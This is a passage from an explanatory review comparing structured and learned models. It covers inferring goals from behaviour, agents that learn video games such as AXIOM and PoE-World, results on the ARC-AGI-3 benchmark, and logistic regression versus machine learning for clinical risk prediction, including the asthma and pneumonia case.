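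LIRAS used a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When this model answered the food truck questions directly from the formal descriptions, without the Bayesian calculation, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. A stronger language model might have made better use of the descriptions. LIRAS is also limited to worlds divided into grid squares, and it needs an explicit list of possible actions.

### What the explicit model still adds

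Language models have improved at the simpler tests, but inferring goals remained harder. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave almost perfect probabilities for where someone with a false belief would look, while GPT-4o did not. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own answered 93.3 per cent of MMToM-QA's belief questions correctly but only 51.5 per cent of its goal questions, about the same as guessing. Longer reasoning does not reliably help. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), o3 and o4-mini did worse on theory-of-mind tasks at higher reasoning effort.

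Yi and colleagues raised Claude's score on the goal questions to 89.0 per cent without any Bayesian inference. In their method, the language model translates the story into formal actions, and an ordinary program carries out those actions and records where everything is and who has seen what. The language model then answers from that record. With GPT-4o, the method scored 88.3 per cent on the whole of MMToM-QA, compared with 83.0 per cent for AutoToM with the same language model. AutoToM also organizes the facts of the story before it calculates any probabilities, so much of its advantage may come from that step.

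Kim and colleagues' experiments provide similar evidence. In their method, a language model tracks four weighted guesses about what a person is thinking. Across three language models and three benchmarks, removing the step that works out what the person perceived lowered scores by 11.6 percentage points on average, while giving all the guesses equal weight lowered them by only 3.7.

Evidence also suggests that inference adds accuracy once the record is right. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of their method's remaining errors and found that 27 were failures of reasoning from a correct record. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines a record of who had access to which events with a Bayesian model. Using GPT-4o, this system scored 95.0 per cent on MMToM-QA. On 300 questions about what one person thinks another wants, it scored 96.7 per cent, compared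 with 76.0 per cent for matching the evidence directly to the possible answers. When someone had missed an object being moved, the record raised accuracy about that person's belief from 22 to 99 per cent.

All the language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help. The apparent gain also depends on how the model is prompted. GPT-4o alone scored 44.0 per cent on MMToM-QA in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but 61.4 per cent in Yi and colleagues' tests, where it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

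It is less clear whether structured models are better calibrated. In the food truck task, AutoToM's probabilities matched people's ratings better than those of any of three language models, with correlations of 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs. When the observed figure could see everything, o3-mini matched people slightly better than AutoToM. However, these comparisons measured agreement with people, not calibration.

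Explicit variables make errors easier to find. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an apprentice replaces the peanut butter in a chef's soup with tomato paste, and AutoToM wrongly infers that the chef knows about the swap. Its record lists the chef as having seen the tomato paste. A user can spot and correct that entry, and the program then recalculates the answer. A language model's explanation is a less reliable guide. Ying and colleagues found factual mistakes and illogical statements in o3's justifications even when its ratings resembled people's.

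### People who do not plan well

The main objection to inverse planning is that people are not approximately rational planners. They forget things, follow habits and fail to think ahead. The rationality parameter allows for mistakes, but it treats them as independent and makes worse ones less likely. A false belief or a bad plan can produce a whole series of poor actions, and the model will then assign a high probability to the wrong goal.

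Supporters of inverse planning reply that the model can include these limitations. Adding beliefs to the model explains some mistakes, as with the missing phone. In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended the method to people with limited ability to plan, and LIRAS builds on that work. In 2021 Arwa Alanqary and colleagues modelled the mistakes such people make.

A change to the corridor example shows how allowing for limited planning affects the inference. Suppose the phone is now behind a locked door at the east end, and the key is beside the coffee machine. A good planner would walk west whether she wanted the phone or coffee, so two steps east would count as slips under either goal and leave the probability of each at 0.5. If the model allows a 5 per cent chance that she does not think about the key until she reaches the door, the probability that she wants the phone rises to 0.79 after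 the same two steps.

Each such allowance adds an assumption that could be wrong and gives the model more ways to explain any action. A walk west could mean the woman wants coffee, is fetching the key or has forgotten where her phone is. Her movements alone may not distinguish these explanations, so the inferred goal depends more on the priors. More data about how often people forget or fail to plan would help set those priors.

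The published results do little to settle how serious the objection is. Gelpí and colleagues designed their ten routes themselves, and the character that AutoToM assisted in the simulated home was a program. Even a close match with human ratings may show only that observers expect other people to act rationally, and that expectation could be wrong.

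## Learning a new video game from little play

In the maze test of goal inference, the planner could calculate how useful each action was because it had the rules of the game. A program that starts an unfamiliar video game has to discover the rules by playing, and usually how to score as well. In each step, it chooses an action, receives the next image, and sometimes gains or loses points. These steps are its task data.

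### Why learning from pixels takes so many steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose the actions that bring the most reward, which in a video game usually means points. Most programs that learn to play from the screen use trained neural networks. BBF uses a network to estimate how much reward will eventually follow each action. PPO trains a network that gives each action a probability, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. DreamerV3 trains a network to predict how the game will respond, then practises on play simulated from those predictions.

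An image of 210 by 160 pixels contains 100,800 colour values. The network has to learn from examples which values belong to a ball, that it is the same ball after it moves, and which objects on the screen affect the score. Each training update also changes the network only slightly, so a single event, such as losing a point, has little effect until the network has trained on many similar ones.

Rewards can be very rare too. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns the first points by collecting a key. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoE-World* that reaching the key takes at least 100 actions, each chosen from eight options. A program that acts at random will hardly ever reach it, and until it does, it gets no reward to show which actions are better. The researchers trained PPO for 20 million steps, more than eleven days of continuous play at normal speed,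 and it never scored.

A program that assumes the screen shows objects has much less to learn. It can describe a ball with nine numbers for its position, velocity, colour and size, so five objects take 45 numbers instead of 100,800. It can also assume that objects keep moving smoothly until something happens to them, and that similar objects behave alike. Developmental psychologists call such assumptions core knowledge, because even infants seem to have them.

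### How AXIOM models a game

*AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent built on these assumptions by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities. AXIOM is a structured model with no neural network, but it decides during play how many objects, types and rules it needs. At each step, it does the following:

1. **Find the objects.** AXIOM treats each pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It represents each object as a Gaussian cloud with a centre, a colour, a width and a height, and assigns every pixel to one of the clouds.
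2. **Sort them into types.** Objects with similar colours and shapes count as the same type, so what AXIOM learns about one ball applies to the others.
3. **Describe how each one moves.** AXIOM keeps a library of simple motions, which all the objects share.
4. **Predict what happens next.** A model of interactions records which motions and rewards tend to follow which situations. A situation includes the object's type and position, the nearest other object and its distance, and the player's action.

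Each motion in the library is a linear rule,

next state = Dx + b

where x is the list of numbers describing the object, and D and b are fixed for that motion. For a ball in free flight, the rule adds the velocity to the position, exactly as the constant velocity model does for pedestrians. Another rule might describe a paddle moving left. No single linear rule can describe a ball that flies, bounces and flies again, but AXIOM can describe it by switching between rules. The interaction model predicts when to switch.

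All four parts grow in the same way. When a new observation y arrives, AXIOM calculates its expected log probability under each existing component, such as a motion or an object type. It adds a new component if the highest of these values is below

log p₀(y) + log α

where p₀(y) is the probability of y under a blank component, and a larger α makes growth more likely. One surprising event can therefore produce a new rule immediately.

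But rules learned from single events are too specific. If a ball hits the bottom of the screen on the left and the player loses a point, and later the same happens on the right, AXIOM has two rules, neither of which covers the middle. Every 500 steps, it tries merging pairs of components in the interaction model, and keeps a merger if the combined rule predicts rewards and motions at least as well. Merging adds together the evidence for the two rules and counts their shared prior only once. The merged rule can then predict that the player will lose a point wherever a ball hits the bottom.

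To choose an action, AXIOM uses its model to predict the results of up to 512 sequences of 32 actions. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward, plus a small bonus for the information it should provide about how objects interact. It then takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again. The bonus encourages exploration early in training and shrinks as the model's uncertainty decreases.

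### Ten games in 10,000 steps

The AXIOM paper compares its agent with BBF and DreamerV3 on ten simple games, with ten runs per game. The table gives the average total reward over 10,000 steps. A negative score means the agent lost more points than it gained. The total includes the early steps, so an agent that learns quickly has more time to collect points.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
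| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied for highest in two. Its lead was very large in Hunt and Gold, where the networks had learned almost nothing useful, but in Impact it was small compared with the variation between runs. AXIOM's average was lower than both networks' in Cross and Drive, although the paper *AXIOM* describes the agent as better or on par in every game.

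AXIOM was also much smaller, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. The difference in running time was less pronounced because planning takes up most of AXIOM's computing time. AXIOM and BBF both took about half an hour to complete a game's 10,000 steps, and DreamerV3 took two and a half hours.

The team also tested AXIOM with parts removed. Without merging, the score fell from 206 to 48 in Hunt and from 190 to 45 in Gold, where rules learned in one part of the screen have to apply in others. In Cross, removing merging raised the score from −68 to −34. Removing the exploration bonus instead raised it to −7, the best of any method, so exploring seems to have lost more points than it gained in that game. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation for why removing merging helped in Cross,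 which is that early merging discourages exploration.

In another version, the researchers set how close two objects must be to affect each other in AXIOM's model. With this one setting tuned for each game, AXIOM's average was higher than both networks' in all ten games, including Cross and Drive. Such knowledge is easy to add to a structured model, but finding the right value takes extra play that the 10,000 steps don't include.

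The main reason for caution is that the team that developed AXIOM also designed the games. Each one shows single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and occasionally interact, which is what AXIOM assumes. The researchers kept the graphics simple so that the test would measure how agents learn motion and control, and they confirmed that the networks improve with more play. The results are good evidence that correct assumptions about objects save a great deal of data, but weaker evidence about AXIOM's usefulness in other games, where finding the objects may be most of the difficulty. They also don't show how well a neural network would do with the same assumptions built in. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand, and they name Atari games and Minecraft as more complex settings for future work.

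### Changing the colours and shapes midway

After 5,000 steps of Explode, the team changed either the shape or the colour of every object. This distribution shift left the rules of the game unchanged. AXIOM handled new shapes well because it still assigned the objects to the right types. With new colours, it created new types and had to relearn how each one behaved. Its performance dropped slightly and then recovered.

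The team could also prevent the drop by having AXIOM identify objects by shape alone, then match each recoloured object to its old type. This works because object identity is a separate part of AXIOM, as the description of the soil is in the gardener's model, and because someone anticipated the kind of change. Matching by shape would fail in a game where two objects have the same shape and only their colours show which one is dangerous.

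AXIOM's model is also fairly easy to inspect. Its predicted futures are lists of objects with positions and colours, and people can draw its interaction rules on a picture of the screen. In Impact, this picture shows a region at the bottom where AXIOM predicts a loss of points if the player misses the ball.

### A game model made of small programs

AXIOM can express only the kinds of rules its designers built in. A program can express almost any rule, but there are far too many possible programs to search through, so earlier researchers limited the search. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues introduced Schema Networks, which learn cause-and-effect rules about objects. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described "theory-based" reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a game's rules in a restricted language and uses them to explore and plan. Piriyakulkij and colleagues observe that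 systems using restricted languages did well on benchmarks designed alongside them, as AXIOM did.

A language model can also limit the search by suggesting programs that are likely to be right. WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write one Python program describing the whole game. This works for simple games on a grid, but a single program becomes harder to find and repair as the game gets more complex. PoE-World instead has GPT-4o write hundreds of very short programs, each describing one regularity. For example, one program might predict that a player on a platform moves left at two pixels per frame when they press left, and another that a player who touches a skull dies.

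The system starts with a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play. It describes short stretches of the recording in words and asks the language model what could have caused each change. It then asks for a program that implements each suggested cause. Many of the suggestions are wrong, so PoE-World gives every program i a weight θᵢ and combines their predictions by multiplication:

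P(next state) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

Suppose a player's horizontal velocity can be −2, 0 or 2, and the player presses left while touching a wall. One program predicts −2, and a program about walls predicts 0. PoE-World assigns most of the probability, say 0.8, to each program's prediction and 0.1 to each alternative. If both programs have a weight of 1, the combined probabilities are 0.47 for −2, 0.47 for 0 and 0.06 for 2. Raising the wall program's weight to 2 changes them to 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01, so the model predicts that the wall will stop the player. A program that makes no prediction in this situation gives all three velocities equal probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

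PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded play as probable as possible, then deletes programs whose weights are close to zero. Fitting a few hundred weights needs much less data than training a network. A separate planner uses the model to look for a route to a goal. After more play, PoE-World adds new programs and fits the weights again.

### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and on Montezuma's Revenge. They also made a variant of each game with familiar objects in new arrangements. The Pong variant had three balls and three opponents, and the Montezuma's Revenge variant had extra ladders and skulls. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one of them reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the player collected the key.

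| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World used its short recording and at most 3,000 further steps. It was clearly the best method with so little play, but it still played Pong poorly, losing by about 21 to 9 on average. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it, and after 20 million it was winning by about 21 to 4. With enough practice, a network can learn the precise timing Pong requires, whereas PoE-World's rules describe the motion only approximately.

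In Montezuma's Revenge, only PoE-World collected the key. Its score of 100 overstates its reliability, because the planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on the variant. PoE-World also had help with the part of the game where PPO fails. Its planner works towards a stated goal, such as touching the key, because the system does not learn what earns points. A person also made the recording to show how the game's objects behave, although it never shows the player reaching the key. PPO had neither the recording nor a stated goal.

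This test differs most from learning from the screen in how it detects objects. Instead of processing pixels, PoE-World uses OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory. The researchers had to correct the tool by hand for both games, which they say makes testing on the full set of Atari games infeasible. AXIOM finds its own objects, but in games with much simpler graphics.

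Prediction accuracy did not always reflect success in play. PoE-World also has rules that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet don't line up with the platform underneath. In Montezuma's Revenge, removing these rules lowered next-frame accuracy only from 31 to 30 per cent, but successful attempts fell from 5 of 9 to 2 of 9. A small error that leaves the player inside a wall can ruin every later step of a plan.

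PoE-World can also help train a network. In one experiment, PPO trained a network first in PoE-World's model and then in the real game. The network did better than random play after 200,000 real steps, compared with a million without training in the model first.

### Complete game programs

In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) return to using one program for the whole game. Their system selects the most informative moments from recorded play, such as collisions and disappearances, and has a language model write a small working copy of the game. The copy tracks every object, applies the rules in a definite order and can draw the result on the screen.

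Each test held one chosen action for eight frames in both the copy and the real game. The copy was right if the player ended up at exactly the same pixel in both. In Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio's copy was right for 48.7 per cent of the chosen actions, compared with 0.3 per cent for PoE-World's. Using the predictions from Mind-Studio's copy, a language model completed five of eight goals in the game.

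The gap probably overstates Mind-Studio's advantage. Requiring an exact match is a hard test for PoE-World, because its predictions are deliberately approximate and errors accumulate over eight frames. PoE-World's own planner took too long to finish, so Dong and colleagues used another planner for both systems. Mind-Studio also receives a file describing each game's objects, controls and fixed layout, including the coordinates of the walls in Montezuma's Revenge. PoE-World predicted better than Mind-Studio in one test on the game Alien with randomly chosen actions. Still, the comparison suggests that a single program can work in a complex game if the language model gets enough background information.

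### ARC-AGI-3 and counting actions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether AI systems can learn new games, rather than decades-old ones like Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Its games are abstract and turn-based, and come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, which require core knowledge about things like objects, but no language or facts about the world.

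A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how far it gets and how many actions it uses. The benchmark therefore measures sample efficiency, since a player acting at random may finish a level but will use many actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent, even though every game is solvable.

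Research & Development World reported that all the leading models scored below 1 per cent when the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies some reasons. The models often correctly identified what an action had done but drew the wrong general rule from it. They also mistook new games for ones in their training data, and sometimes finished a level without learning how the game worked.

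By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. On average it needed about half as many, according to Research & Development World. Astra is a trained neural network, but it in effect wrote a structured model of each game as it played, recording the rules as logical statements and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning.

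These scores depend heavily on what information the model retains between actions. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Another set-up, designed for each company's models, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. The table compares the highest listed scores with those from the standard set-up. The later results come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

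| Model | Highest score | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |

Preserving a model's reasoning seems to matter more than having it reason at length. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to none, as long as it used OpenAI's set-up. In the goal-inference tests, too, much of the benefit came from keeping track of events. But memory cannot make up for a weak model. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games with its reasoning preserved, up from 13.3 per cent when it was not preserved. Smaller recent models score much lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 per cent.

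Leading models can therefore now learn new games of this kind from less play than most people need. This does not necessarily extend to games like Pong, which require quick reactions and precise movement. The run in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent was also expensive, at about $19,000.

### What pre-training supplies

PoE-World learns a game from a recording of under 1,000 frames, but it also relies on a language model that was pre-trained on a vast amount of text and code. That pre-training supplies the hypotheses. If GPT-4o is told that a player touching a ladder has started to move upwards, it can suggest that the ladder is the cause. Countless other programs would fit the same few frames, such as one where players rise whenever a skull is on the left, but the language model rarely proposes them. It therefore acts as a prior over programs. PoE-World then fits weights to the recording,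 giving more influence to the suggestions that match the game.

This prior can be wrong. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fire bullets, which is common in video games but impossible in this one. The models that misidentified ARC-AGI-3 games as familiar ones made a similar error. PoE-World can often correct such mistakes because a false rule predicts the recording badly and loses its weight. Removing one bad part from a single large program is not as simple.

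Pre-training may also have given GPT-4o knowledge of the specific games. People have written about Pong and Montezuma's Revenge for decades, so its training data probably included descriptions of both. The rearranged variants show that PoE-World's rules apply to new layouts, but they do not test whether PoE-World could learn unfamiliar rules. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence on that point, because the benchmark's designers created new games for it and ARC Prize scored the models on a set that is not fully public.

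AXIOM had no pre-training, so its 10,000 steps are all the data it used. Its designers supplied its assumptions about objects directly and can list them, which nobody can do for the assumptions a language model has absorbed. People can inspect the programs that a language model writes, but reading them takes some effort. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, has more than 4,000 lines.

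## Estimating a patient's risk from limited records

A hospital that wants to predict which pneumonia patients will die has records only of patients it has already treated, most of whom survived. It can't collect more data at will, as AXIOM and PoE-World could by playing for longer. The records usually form a table, with one row per patient and one column per fact, such as age or temperature.

Logistic regression is the standard method for such tables. It assumed less than naive Bayes in the earlier comparison. Here it is the structured model, because it assumes more than networks with hidden layers and the other flexible methods it is compared with.

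### From a record to a probability

Logistic regression treats each patient's outcome as a random event, like a seed that may or may not sprout, but with a probability p that depends on the patient's record:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The x's are the predictors, and the b's are coefficients fitted to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

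Suppose a model of death from pneumonia has b₀ = −3.0 and three other coefficients: 0.04 for each year of age above 60, 0.9 for having cancer and 0.7 for breathing fast. (These numbers are invented.) For a woman of 75 who has cancer and breathes normally, the sum is

−3.0 + 15 × 0.04 + 0.9 = −1.5

and her risk is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18 per cent.

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds when one predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Cancer multiplies the odds of death by e^0.9, or about 2.5, for every patient, but its effect on the probability depends on the other predictors. It raises a 4.7 per cent risk to 10.9 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk to 71 per cent.

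The model assumes that the contributions add up and that every extra year of age matters equally. A modeller who doubts this can add a curve for age or a term for the combination of age and cancer, but must think of these additions first. Flexible methods search for such patterns automatically. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data.

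### Events per variable

The number of patients in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. If 80 of 1,000 patients died, the 80 deaths limit what a model can learn about who dies. Statisticians therefore count events per variable, which is the number of patients with the rarer outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. With 80 deaths and ten candidate predictors, there are eight events per variable, which is below the common minimum of ten.

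In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) measured how many events per variable different methods need. They used the records of 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. The datasets had between 7 and 12 predictors.

They copied each patient's record between 6 and 20 times to make larger datasets, then generated new outcomes from a model fitted to the data. They did this with five kinds of model so that each method could learn from data that suited it. They then trained every method on samples of increasing size from one half of the patients and tested it on the other half, repeating each step 100 times.

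They measured accuracy by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They defined a method's optimism as its AUC on the training data minus its AUC on the test half, and counted the events per variable needed to bring this below 0.01.

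To bring its optimism below 0.01, logistic regression usually needed 55 to 127 events per variable in the cancer data, 18 to 23 in the brain injury data and 14 to 28 in the minor head injury data. Its accuracy on test patients levelled off at roughly 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests reached this target only when a random forest had generated the outcomes, and then needed 850 events per variable in the cancer data and 163 in the brain injury data. Support vector machines, which separate the classes with a flexible boundary, and neural networks also needed far more than logistic regression. Neither reached the target in the minor head injury data, where the largest samples had only about 60 events per variable.

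A model with low optimism can still be inaccurate. In the minor head injury data, single decision trees reached low optimism with only 11 to 17 events per variable, but they ranked patients poorly in both training and testing. When logistic regression had generated the outcomes, a tree's AUC was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression.

With about 6,000 events in the cancer data, the assumptions mattered less than one might expect. The table shows the AUC on test patients.

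| Method | Outcomes from logistic regression | Outcomes from a network | Outcomes from a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Neural network | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.869 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.929 |

Only the outcomes generated by the random forest were complex enough to give a flexible method a large advantage. That advantage may be overstated, because copies of the same patient ended up in both halves of the data, and a random forest can come close to memorizing individual records. On the other hand, van der Ploeg and colleagues mostly used default settings, which may have made the flexible methods perform worse, and they note that their three cohorts contained few nonlinear patterns.

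*Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* (Silvey and Liu, 2024) later plotted accuracy against sample size on 16 large clinical datasets with real outcomes. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that work for the estimate that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. It also cites a 2023 review in which 73 per cent of logistic regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum, so the simpler method is often short of data too. Researchers have no established way to calculate the minimum for machine learning, according to *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (2026). These requirements all apply to methods that learn only from the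 table at hand, unlike TabPFN, a network pre-trained on simulated tables.

### Fair and biased comparisons

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 predictors and only eight events per predictor.

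The studies contained 282 usable comparisons. The reviewers counted a comparison as being at high risk of bias if any of these problems was present or could not be ruled out:

- The testing procedure was flawed, for example because researchers had tuned a model using the test patients.
- Only one method had its predictors selected from the data beforehand.
- The methods received continuous measurements, such as age, in different forms.
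- The methods had different predictors to choose from.
- Only one method received a correction for a rare outcome.

In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to an AUC of 0.85 against 0.80 for logistic regression. Flawed testing would produce such a gap, because flexible methods gain more when information about the test patients leaks into model development.

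The estimate of zero is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, so against a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.80, machine learning might average anything from 0.77 to 0.83. The review also provides little reliable evidence about large tables, because all 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors were at high risk of bias, although even in those the median difference was −0.005. Logistic regression was usually not at its best either, since only seven of the 71 studies had checked whether it needed curves instead of straight lines.

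Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning tends to work well when the inputs largely determine the answer, as in handwriting recognition. Patients' outcomes are often much noisier, which raises the Bayes risk, the lowest expected error any method can achieve.

They also found that 79 per cent of the studies did not discuss calibration, which the AUC does not measure. Researchers commonly damage calibration by discarding survivors until the data contain equal numbers of survivors and deaths. If 10 per cent of patients die, this multiplies the predicted odds of death by nine, so the woman with an 18 per cent risk would receive a prediction of 67 per cent. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, need not change.

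### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

*Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent review of a single medical field in these sources, and its findings broadly match the 2019 result. It covers 90 studies of preterm birth, stillbirth and babies small for their gestational age. In the 48 studies that reported an AUC for both methods, the best machine-learning model typically beat the best logistic regression by 0.01 for preterm birth and small babies, and by 0.02 for stillbirth. Only the stillbirth difference was statistically significant, and it was based on few studies. A separate pooled analysis found a gain of 0.03 for preterm birth, but results varied greatly between studies.

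These gains are small even though the median study had 18,201 women, many more than in the 2019 review. They may also be overestimated, because every study had a high risk of bias in how it evaluated its models. Some models used information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction, such as the baby's birth weight. Studies published since 2022 were no better in this respect than earlier ones.

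Reviews of other conditions are mixed. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (2025) reports that complex models for predicting complications after a heart attack did very well on training data. On validation data, they scored 0.76 on a generalized form of the AUC, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict when clot removal will fail to help stroke patients. It gives a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87, and 0.81 for machine-learning models, with a range of 0.65 to 0.98. Small samples may partly explain the wider range.

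Two reviews favour machine learning, but their comparisons are less direct. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for conventional scores in predicting death after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The conventional scores were standard formulas from earlier research, so the machine-learning models may have gained from newer data as well as from flexibility. The machine-learning group also included a logistic regression. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (2025) found that machine learning predicted better for every cancer except cervical cancer, but it counted some penalized regressions as machine learning, and the studies it covered did not consistently test conventional models.

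Larger comparisons show a modest advantage for flexible methods. *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods* (2022) cites an earlier benchmark of 243 datasets in which random forests had an AUC 0.041 higher than logistic regression on average. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) gives typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees, each built to correct the errors left by the previous ones. Neural networks improved little on boosted trees. But these ranges come from studies with different diseases, patients and predictors, so the method cannot explain the whole gap. On two US health surveys, neural networks ranked people competitively, but their yes-or-no decisions at a fixed cut-off were sometimes far worse.

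The 2019 finding therefore needs only a small revision. On tables with a few dozen predictors, flexible methods sometimes raise AUC by a few hundredths, and more data makes such a gain more likely. Better predictors may improve accuracy more than flexible methods do. In the perinatal studies that used information from late in pregnancy, models with that information always predicted best, although by then doctors have less time to act. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals would gain more from accurate and complete records than from more complex models.

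### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A US project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict death from pneumonia, but accuracy on test patients was not enough. Doctors would have used the predictions to decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, and on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

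The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The computer scientist Rich Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). They considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

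Test records could not reveal the problem because they came from the same hospitals under the same policy. Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. If all the asthmatic patients in the test records had intensive care, a prediction of 5 per cent is calibrated, and a model that predicts 20 per cent scores worse. The error appears only when doctors act on the prediction and send asthmatic patients home. Sending them home changes the mechanism behind the outcome, which is the harder form of distribution shift.

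The team could have corrected the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but rejected it because nobody could tell what similar patterns it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more care. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a coefficient that anyone could see and change.

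Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tried to avoid giving up accuracy for readability. Their model keeps the sum in logistic regression but replaces the straight lines with curves learned from data, and adds some terms for pairs of predictors:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can look at each fⱼ as a graph. The graph for age rises from about −0.25 below the age of 50 to about 0.35 at 85, an increase that multiplies the odds of death by 1.8. The model is a hybrid in a modest sense, since people choose the additive form and the data determine the shape of each graph.

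They tested it on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original project and on nearly 300,000 patients at a large hospital who were at risk of readmission within 30 days. The table gives the AUC on test patients.

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive curves with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
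| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

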